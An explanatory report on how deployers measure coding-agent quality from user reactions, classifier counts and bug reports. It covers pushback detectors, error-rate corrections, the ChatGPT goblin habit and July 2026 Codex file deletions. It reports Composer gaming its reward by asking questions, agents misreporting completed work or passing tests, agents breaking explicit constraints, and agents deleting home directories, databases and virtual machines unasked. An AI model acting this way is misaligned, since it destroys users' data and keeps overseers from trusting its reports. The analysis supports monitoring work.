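SWE-chat also shows how hard it is to compare action signals over time. Its two releases seem to contradict each other. Between April and September 2026, surviving code rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, but pushback also rose, from about 41% of turns to 45.7%.

In those months, the sample grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% as developers contributed more sessions with other agents.

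The change in agents can't explain the rise in surviving code by itself. Suppose the survival rates for Claude Code and for the other agents combined each stayed constant over time, and sessions with each produced similar amounts of code. The change in agents would then raise the average by 15 points only if Claude Code's rate were about 30% and the other agents' rate were more than 120%, which is impossible.

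A shift toward "vibe coding," in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, also doesn't fully explain the increase in the share of agent code that users keep. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Users keep 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when people and agents write the code together. At those rates, even a complete switch from shared coding to vibe coding would add only about nine points. Baumann and colleagues also caution that vibe coders may keep more because they check less, in which case part of the increase would reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

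New projects could account for more of the increase. The dataset roughly tripled, so about two-thirds of the September sessions were new. If the older third still had a survival figure of 44.3%, the new sessions would need a figure of about 67% to produce the September average, which is high but plausible. The new projects may have been easier, their developers less picky, or the agents better. Developers of coding agents kept releasing new models during this period, so some real improvement in the agents is likely.

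By the same arithmetic, pushback in the new sessions is about 48%, seven points above the April figure. Baumann and colleagues describe pushback as relatively stable over the collection period. A seven-point difference might fit that description, but the measurement may also have changed.

The pushback rate is more sensitive to such changes because it relies on a language model to label messages as pushback. On 100 hand-labeled messages, the chosen model separated pushback from other messages with 79% accuracy. The other models the team tested ranged from 69% to 83%. Replacing the labeling model or rewording its instructions could therefore move the pushback rate by several points even if users wrote the same messages. The measure of surviving code doesn't depend on these labels, because a program computes it by replaying the agent's edits and comparing the lines.

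Both trends could also be real. Better agents may encourage people to attempt larger projects, which give them more to object to. A user who keeps asking for changes until the code is right may also commit more of it. Coding efficiency would partly hide this benefit, since each line the agent replaces along the way lowers the metric.

To distinguish between these explanations, one could relabel the April sessions with the September method and compare only repositories that contributed in both periods, separating the results by agent and type of task. If pushback still rose, a change in the sample or the labels would be a much weaker explanation. Deployers face the same problem when they compare this month's logs with last month's, but they can usually address it more easily by running two versions at once.

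### Comparing versions side by side

Heule and Katz say Cursor runs A/B tests of different harness versions on real users. It compares the versions' Keep Rates and has a language model judge users' satisfaction from their replies. In one test, using a more expensive model to summarize the agent's context made a negligible difference in quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

In November 2025, Cursor reported that semantic search, which lets the agent find code by meaning instead of by exact text, improved code retention and reduced dissatisfied user requests. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that retention rose by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in large codebases. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer, large codebases here are repositories with at least 1,000 files, and the average increase is probably small because many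 requests don't use the search tool or benefit from it.

If the tool had no effect in smaller repositories, the two figures would imply that large ones supplied about 12% of the code in the test. At that share, a bug that cut retention by 2.6% only in large repositories would lower the overall figure by just 0.3%. A deployer could easily miss that drop unless it looked at large repositories separately.

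GitHub also uses similar measures. *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The second figure is a better measure of lasting usefulness because it excludes suggestions that users accepted and then deleted, but it can rise simply because suggestions get longer.

After a release, Cursor keeps monitoring the agent's tools for unusual numbers of failures. It sorts expected errors by cause, and one category covers actions the user aborted. Heule and Katz explain that alerts compare these errors with a separate baseline for each tool and each model, because models make mistakes at different rates. Otherwise, users who switched to a more error-prone model could trigger an alarm even though neither model had changed.

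Action signals become less reliable when a deployer trains on them, as thumbs ratings do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for Composer, its coding model. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

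But Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. The questions could seem considerate and were sometimes useful, but the share of responses that contained edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

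A deployer tracking only the survival rate of edits could easily have missed this. If an agent stops attempting the edits that users are most likely to reject, a larger share of its remaining edits should survive, even though it does less of the work. Deployers that track survival should therefore also track how often the agent makes edits.

Longer tasks will change these signals again. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background for hours before users judge the whole result. Users would then react less often, though each reaction would be more informative, and a fault could affect many hours of work before the first user checked the results.

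## Corrections that users write in the conversation

Deployers can usually learn more about why a user objected from a message such as "I told you not to touch the tests" than from the user stopping the agent. Users write these corrections to get their work done, so deployers receive many more of them than ratings. Because there are too many messages for staff to read, deployers use a language model to identify the corrections. The number it finds can change because users write different messages or because the model labels the same kind of message differently.

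### How a model labels feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts written feedback into five categories. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

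| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Error with a correction | Points out a mistake and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Error without a correction | Only points out the mistake | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
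| Praise | Confirms or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The categories differ in how useful they are for diagnosis. When a user points out an error and supplies the correction, an engineer can see what the user expected. Someone can detect rephrasing only by comparing two messages. A request for clarification may mean that the answer was on the right track. Users rarely praise a model, probably because praise, unlike a correction, doesn't help them get a better answer. A count of written feedback will therefore show new faults more readily than improvements.

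To label conversations automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model the five definitions, an example of each and the full conversation. The model had to return the category and the user's exact words. A script then threw out any answer whose quotation didn't appear in the user's messages. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings. In one chat, a user asked the model how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labeling model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader had considered it a new question.

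The open model Mixtral flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human labels, a precision of 43%. It caught a little over half of the passages that people had labeled, which is its recall. People don't fully agree on these labels either. When a second person relabeled some of the conversations, Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

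Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at 100 conversations from 2019 and found only 11 pieces of feedback, less than half the frequency in the newer chats, even though annotators had marked 48 chatbot mistakes in the same sample. Complaints became more common over a few years while the models got much better. This may be because people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

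### What detectors find and miss

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same categories but labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS and WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers cross-checked about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its exact category.

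Their automatic detector had a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. More than 60% of the messages in the sample contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been about as precise. The detector used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

The comparison between prompts is less dated. With Don-Yehiya's prompt, the same model had a precision of 76% and a recall of 27%. Together with the new prompt's figures, these imply that the new prompt flagged about 65% more messages in the same conversations, so switching prompts would look like a surge of complaints on a deployer's chart.

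Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They read examples and saw users praising models for complying with improper requests. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it during a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. More praise could therefore result from weaker safeguards. The effect on a deployer's overall numbers would probably be small, since models refused fewer than 3% of requests in these data.

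People agree more when labeling coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues divided pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.83 for the exact label and 0.89 for pushback in general. Their automatic labeler, Qwen3.5-9B, chose the right label 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 74% of the time but was too expensive, because the labeler has to read the whole session up to each message. A deployer with millions of sessions faces the same trade-off between accuracy and cost.

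A detector can use hindsight if it waits for the session to end. *SWE-WhatIf*, from November 2026, has GPT-5.6 Terra read how a session ended and then go through it from the start, recording whether the user continued, corrected, objected, reverted the work or repeated a request. The model then lists the actions that drew pushback. The researchers replayed 89 sessions with simulated users, telling one agent to avoid the listed actions and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23. This suggests that the listed actions matter, although the simulated users were based on the same recordings. The only kappa the paper gives for its labels, 0.652, is for errors by the simulated users, so it doesn't measure how accurately the model finds pushback.

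*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a detector from Amazon that looks for corrections, repeated requests, abandoned sessions and tool errors. A second model then works backward from the user's correction to find the instruction or document that misled the agent. It found the right step in 72.7% of cases. Zhao and colleagues developed the system on a real company's agent but tested it on 75 synthetic sessions. Only 15 of those had no dissatisfied user, which is too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary sessions would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 15.

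All of these detectors look for dissatisfaction that a reader can see. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Detectors had to judge from the user's next message whether the preceding response was one of these. Scores are the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at different levels of strictness. Random guessing scores 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying response. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The best detectors reached 33%, and one of them was a far smaller model trained on part of the data.

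The dataset is small, but the result suggests that a more powerful model would not solve the whole problem. Many dissatisfied users write their next message as if nothing were wrong, while others seem dissatisfied when they aren't. For example, one user received an explanation of a search function and replied with a line of code, and the GPT detector classified the change of topic as a complaint. Some messages can be understood only alongside the user's previous one. When a user who had asked for an Instagram bio wrote just "SHORTER," detectors that measured the change between the two messages did better.

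### Failures in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues came closer to what a deployer would need by applying one detector to 20 months of coding sessions. Developers had published 14,789 of the sessions through SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and another 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat. About 12,200 sessions used an IDE, a code editor with the agent built in. The others used a CLI, a command-line tool such as Claude Code, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

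In the first stage, GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It listed the episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Each episode had to include a visible objection from the developer, and the model had to support it with quotations and turn numbers.

This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. The researchers checked 100 and found two recurring mistakes. The model sometimes flagged problems that the developer never complained about, such as an unrequested change. It also marked the agent at fault for things that weren't recorded in the log, such as a file edit made outside the conversation.

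In the second stage, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 episodes (53.9%). Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and estimated a precision of 0.93. They also rated how completely the system had covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

The next table gives the share of episodes with each symptom. An episode can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

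| Symptom | All | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

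In a typical constraint violation, a developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent built a full migration. In one inaccurate self-report, the agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer immediately hit an error about a missing database column. About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in one of them the agent's changes destroyed user data.

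In Tang's study, CLI sessions had about 5 breakdown episodes per 100 user turns. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of all turns, even though the two studies share some data. Much of the gap comes from their counting rules. Tang's system counts a whole breakdown as one episode, however many messages the developer writes about it, and drops any claim without firm evidence. A deployer can compare this month's rate with last month's only if it used the same rules for both.

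### Did the agents change?

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code, misdiagnoses and overreach shrank. These changes in share don't by themselves show that agents became better at programming but less obedient and less honest, because a category's share can grow even when its rate per user turn falls.

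The growing shares don't support that conclusion, because a failure can take up a larger share of episodes while becoming less common. Tang's own comparison of IDE and CLI sessions shows how:

| | Episodes per 100 turns | Share that violate a constraint | Violations per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE | 13.2 | 32.3% | 4.3 |
| CLI | 5.1 | 49.5% | 2.5 |

Constraint violations make up a much larger share of episodes in the CLI, yet developers there object to them less often per turn. Similarly, if the overall episode rate halves over time while the rate of constraint violations stays constant, their share doubles. Deployers should therefore plot each kind of failure per turn or per session, not as a percentage of all failures.

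The fall in the overall rate is harder to interpret. The trend line drops by 0.000264 episodes per turn per day, or about 12 per 100 turns over the 15 months. CLI sessions are concentrated in the later months and have 8.1 fewer episodes per 100 turns than IDE sessions. A complete switch from IDE to CLI could therefore account for about two-thirds of the fall, even if neither kind of agent changed. The actual switch was partial, so it probably explains less. Tang and colleagues report the falling rate only for the two groups combined.

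Constraint violations grew as a share of episodes in both IDE and CLI sessions, so the move to the CLI can't fully explain the increase. The evidence that inaccurate self-reports became more common is weaker. Their share grew significantly overall, but the increase within each group was small enough to be due to chance. Since CLI agents have a higher share of these reports, the move to the CLI may have produced much of the trend.

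The data can't separate the effects of other changes. SpecStory's exports don't record which model the agent used, so nobody can compare the rate before and after a particular release. Different developers joined at different times and may have brought easier or harder projects. Developers may also have learned to write more rules for their agents, and an agent with 20 rules has more chances to break one than an agent with three.

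The trend is statistically very strong but not conclusive, because sessions from the same project are not independent. A session was more likely to contain a failure if the previous session in the same project had one (52% against 34%). A few large projects can therefore move the average more than a simple test assumes.

Some of the decline probably reflects better models, but these data can't show how the agents changed on comparable requests. A deployer could measure that change better by following the same users on the same kinds of task and recording the model and harness version for every session.

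### When the classifier changes

Tang and colleagues at least used the same labeling model and instructions for every month. If a deployer replaces its labeling model halfway through the year, that change could also explain any trend.

Suppose users push back in 100 of every 1,000 messages. The classifier catches 80% of these, which is its sensitivity, another name for recall. It also correctly ignores 95% of the other 900 messages, which is its specificity. It flags 80 real cases and 45 false ones, or 12.5% of all messages. In general:

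**flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

If specificity falls to 93%, the classifier still flags 80 real cases but also flags 63 false ones, and the flagged rate rises to 14.3%. The chart shows one-seventh more pushback, although users are pushing back just as often as before.

The same two-point slip distorts the flagged rate more when a complaint is rare. If only 1% of messages report a deleted file, for example, most flags are false even before the slip, which then raises the flagged rate from about 5.8% to 7.7%, an increase of a third.

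Changes of this size are easy to cause. When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of common mistakes from their second stage, it kept 74% of the episodes instead of 56%. They checked 30 of the additional episodes, and 27 were false. Switching to another company's model made less difference. On 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 valid episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340.

A classifier's accuracy can change even when its model and prompt stay the same, because the conversations change. For example, if an update makes an agent ask more questions before it starts work, users may reply, "No, the second one," and the classifier may count some of these answers as corrections. Longer sessions can also affect accuracy. Tang's system shortens long agent replies to fit the session into the model's input, keeping up to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones.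 In a test on 30 sessions, the episodes it found with and without this shortening overlapped by 82%.

### Correcting the count

If the deployer knows how often the classifier errs, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work. In the example, a flagged rate of 14.3%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93% give (0.143 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.93 − 1), or 10%, the true rate.

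The formula works only with up-to-date error rates. If the deployer still assumes a specificity of 95%, it gets 12.4% and reports an increase that never happened. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates weekly testing in a pandemic, relies on the same condition. Given enough data, the correction is unbiased as long as the test's accuracy stays constant.

Outdated error rates do more damage when the classifier is weak. In the original example, the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0.75, and a one-point error in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.2 points. If sensitivity is 40% and specificity is 85%, the denominator is 0.25, and the same error moves the estimate by 3.6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem when researchers compare several models but measure the judge's accuracy only once. The judge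 may make different mistakes on each model's output, and a small denominator magnifies the difference. The same problem can arise when a deployer compares an old agent with a new one.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when its denominator is zero, which happens when the classifier flags real and false cases equally often. The GPT-4o-mini detector was close to that point, so no correction could have made its counts accurate.

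To track error rates, a deployer can keep a fixed sample of human-labeled messages and run the classifier on it before and after every change to its model or prompt. Suppose the sample includes 1,000 messages without pushback. If the old version flags 50 of them and the new one flags 70, specificity on that sample has fallen from 95% to 93%. Because the messages are identical, the drop must come from the classifier, whereas a gap of 20 between two different samples of 1,000 could be due to chance.

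Sensitivity takes more work to measure because real pushback is scarcer. If 10% of messages contain real pushback, people have to read 1,000 random messages to find about 100 real cases. A sensitivity estimate of 80% from 100 cases has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labeling effort that makes the final estimate less uncertain.

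A fixed sample can't show how the classifier handles new kinds of messages, such as answers to the agent's new questions, so people also need to label some recent messages each month. If the classifier does worse on both the old and new messages, the classifier has changed. If it does worse only on the new ones, the conversations have probably changed. Labelers may also become stricter or more lenient over time, which the deployer can check by mixing some of the old messages into each new batch.

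## Bug reports and other free-text complaints

Classifiers can count only the kinds of complaint defined in advance. If an agent starts adding a cheerful sign-off to every file it edits, a classifier might record a few more corrections, but a user who writes a bug report will mention the sign-off. Free-text reports can therefore alert a deployer to behavior that nobody thought to measure. A good report also includes details engineers need, such as when the problem began, which version the user was running and how to reproduce it.

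Few users write bug reports or other free-text complaints, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a problem is. The reports are more useful for identifying problems that deployers can then look for in all users' sessions.

### From complaints to a measurement

Removing duplicates comes first, because one incident can produce many reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, groups four articles about one user's loss of files in July 2026 under *Incident 1671*. It lists another user's lost database separately, also with four reports, so a simple count could give eight reports for two losses. Drug regulators face the same problem because patients, health workers and manufacturers may each report the same side effect, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. But if several people independently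 describe the same symptom, the deployer should keep all their reports, since the number of people affected is part of the evidence.

The next step is to extract the symptom and the circumstances from each report. The forum complaint *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, from around the start of June 2026, is more detailed than most but still leaves large gaps.

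| What an engineer needs | What the user wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Seven kinds of misbehavior, such as editing unrelated files and reporting a "PASS" without a live check | One full example, with the instruction and the agent's response |
| Start of the problem | "In the last few days" | The last good session and the first bad one |
| Model | Nothing at first; a later post names GPT-5.4 | The reasoning setting |
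| Harness | Nothing | The version of Codex, and whether it was the app or the command-line tool |
| Task | Small, isolated patches to a Windows project | The code and the session log |

In the later post, the user reports that Codex went back to normal on the same project after a switch to GPT-5.5. The user had also adopted a much stricter routine, in which Codex makes one change at a time, lists the files and waits for approval. Either the new model or the new routine could explain the improvement.

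The replies make the complaint harder to interpret. Several people agree that Codex has become worse at following instructions, but two of them are using GPT-5.5, the model that had solved the first user's problem. One says the decline began in the last week, and another has been complaining for a month. Others suspect contradictory instructions or Codex's `/goal` feature. One of the GPT-5.5 users gives the kind of example that the original post lacks. After the user told Codex that listing missing features as "planned" was unacceptable, it deleted the word "planned" from the project's README and still didn't build the features.

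A form can fill some of these gaps. Codex's issue form on GitHub has fields for the version, subscription, model and platform. The opening lines of lasertiger's issue, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, show that the user was running version 0.166.0 with GPT-6 Sol at medium effort on Linux. Reports may also include the agent's account of what happened, which engineers should check against the log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions an agent that claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

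The deployer can then cluster the reports, usually with software that groups descriptions by meaning. Grouping by symptom alone would put nearly the whole forum thread into one cluster, "Codex ignores instructions." Also separating the reports by model and start date gives several small groups that may have different causes. Both groupings are usually worth trying, because a fault in the harness could affect every model, while a fault in one model would show up in only one group.

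"Codex ignores instructions" is also too vague to measure. A testable version is that, since the start of June, GPT-5.4 has more often edited files in sessions where the user asked only for a diagnosis. Another of the user's complaints is even easier to test, because a program can search the logs for sessions where the agent reports that a test passed and check whether it ran one.

Finally, the deployer measures how often the behavior occurs in a random sample of all sessions, including those of users who never complained, and compares that rate with earlier weeks and other models. If the rate hasn't changed, users may have only just noticed an old behavior, or the deployer may be measuring the wrong thing. When Codex tasks were slow in 2025, for instance, Tibo and the Codex team found the repeated retries only by going back to individual sessions.

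An engineer can check a reproducible case quickly by running the same request many times on the old and new versions. Deployers can also keep such cases as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that family of models, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The overall figure is probably the better guide to progress, because the test consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, and a new model may avoid those mistakes while making others.

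### How accurately software matches complaints to changes

Researchers have studied similar methods on app reviews for years. *The Role of User Reviews in App Updates* (2022) used Word2Vec, an older technique for comparing the meanings of words, to match reviews to 35 release notes. For each note, the software picked the 80 closest reviews, or 2,800 in total. Only 37.2% were relevant, and some notes had no relevant reviews. The low precision is partly because the method had to pick 80 reviews even if fewer were relevant. About 47% of the relevant reviews came after the release in question, and so could reveal a fault it had introduced.

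*Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2024) did better on a narrower task. Its tool, Radiation, used reviews to predict which features developers would remove. Across 115 apps and about 190,000 reviews, it had a precision of 83% and a recall of 48%, so if developers removed 100 features, it would predict 48 and raise about ten false alarms. It missed some removals because no review had mentioned the feature.

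Neither study tested whether reviews can reveal a regression, where something that used to work no longer does. The results are still relevant because a deployer also has to connect complaints to product changes, and it will miss any change that nobody mentions. Current language models would probably match texts to release notes better than Word2Vec, but that wouldn't help with a side effect the developers don't know about, as when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins.

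### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

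The complaints gave OpenAI a reason to look at the model's tone, but they didn't mention goblins. The researcher suggested the two words to look for, and without that suggestion, a check of other phrases could have missed them. OpenAI doesn't say that mentioning the creatures made the model seem overfamiliar, and it may have been only a small part of the reason.

OpenAI did not find the result especially alarming at the time. That was reasonable, since a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and a rare word can still be rare after a large percentage increase in its use. The company hasn't published how often the words appeared before GPT-5.1.

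ChatGPT's mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then, Gizmodo reports, users were complaining about the word itself, which some said appeared in "almost every conversation." OpenAI investigated again, comparing groups of users, and found that many of the mentions were in conversations with people who had chosen "Nerdy," one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language."

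The prompt partly explained the style, but mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

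This still didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without that prompt. Their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The company thinks later training can reinforce such a habit. If engineers train the model to imitate its own earlier answers, and some of those mention goblins, it becomes more likely to mention them again. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

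After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

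More than three months passed between the first measurement and the second investigation. Breaking down the November count by personality might have revealed the link to Nerdy earlier, if the pattern already existed then. That check would have taken little enough effort to be worth doing even for a problem too minor to justify a full investigation.

### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have a standard way to look for such concentrations. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a study of a veterinary drug, gives the example of two human painkillers. Paracetamol had 727 reports in 2024 and meloxicam had 10, but far more people may have taken paracetamol.

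Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing shares of reports. It tests whether a symptom makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. The same method works for agents if versions take the place of drugs. Suppose a deployer has 1,050 reports:

| | Reports of deleted files | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 12 | *b* = 138 |
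| Other versions | *c* = 9 | *d* = 891 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share in the first row divided by the share in the second:

**PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]**

Deleted files are the complaint in 12 of the new version's 150 reports (8%) and 9 of the other versions' 900 (1%), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 8. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* treats a PRR above 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases.

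Another common measure is the reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, which is about 8.6 in this example. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error of its logarithm, √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), is about 3.6 to 21. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* requires at least three reports and a lower confidence limit above 1, so this example would meet both criteria.

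If users of the new version are twice as likely to report problems of every kind, *a* and *b* both double and the PRR stays the same. But the PRR also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with deleted files, so it can change even when the number of reported deletions stays at 12. If the new version is also slow and users file another 150 reports about that, reports of deleted files fall to 4% of its total and the PRR drops to 4. If the deployer instead fixes a login problem and *b* falls from 138 to 63, the PRR rises to 16.

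The method also can't show how likely a failure is. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that reports contain no information about people who took a drug and had no problem. Similarly, twelve reports of deleted files could come from 10,000 sessions or 10 million. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* says the method can generate hypotheses but can't establish the real risk or prove cause and effect.

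People outside the company who count complaints on GitHub have the same limitation, but a deployer knows how many sessions each version handled. Suppose the new version ran in 100,000 sessions and the others in 900,000. The new version has 12 reports of deleted files per 100,000 sessions and the others have one, so the ratio is 12, compared with a PRR of 8. The two ratios differ because the new version also gets 50% more reports of all kinds per session. The PRR is the fairer comparison if the new version's users just complain more readily, but the rate per session is fairer if the version is also worse in other ways.

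OpenAI could avoid this choice in the goblin investigation because it searched ChatGPT's responses instead of counting complaints. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." All other responses, 97.5% of the total, contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio of the two rates is:

**(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78**

On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response. OpenAI could compare the rates because it knew the number of responses in both groups. The comparison helped the company decide where to look, but it still needed the audit of its training rewards to find the cause, since people who choose a nerdy personality may, for example, also ask more questions about fantasy games. The remaining third of the mentions came from other responses, a sign that retiring one personality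 wouldn't solve the whole problem.

### When a few reports are enough

People didn't need a ratio to take the file deletions of July 2026 seriously. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. He was running GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that gives the agent a lot of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database, a sub-agent (a second agent that the main one had started) mishandled `$HOME`, a variable that contains the location of that folder, and then ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

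Within days, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his production database. A third developer, Joey Kudish, described a loss more like Shumer's. Codex finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory, though he had backups.

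By July 16, OpenAI had investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, its engineering lead for Codex, called "a handful of reports." In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, he said the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, with neither a sandbox (a barrier that limits which files the agent can change) nor the automatic review of risky actions. The model would try to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, and would then delete the folder that `$HOME` normally refers to.

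A few reports were enough here because each contained a lot of evidence. A missing home directory is hard to overlook or mistake for a matter of taste. Codex keeps a log of its commands, so an engineer can check whether the agent deleted the files. Shumer and Kudish independently described similar mistakes, and engineers can test whether such a mistake explains the loss by using a disposable computer, without waiting for more people to lose their files. By contrast, a handful of complaints that an agent "feels lazier" would give them almost nothing to test.

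OpenAI's own tests had also given it reason to believe the reports. Before the release, the company had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue past internal coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, though these were still rare. During internal use, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

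The reports establish that GPT-5.6 could delete a user's files, but they don't show that deletions had become more common. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a GPT-5.4 user describes losing 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from one project. OpenAI called the new deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but a rate can't be calculated from "a handful" of reports alone. To compare the two models, the company would have to search each model's logs for commands that deleted files outside the user's project, then divide the count by that model's number of sessions.

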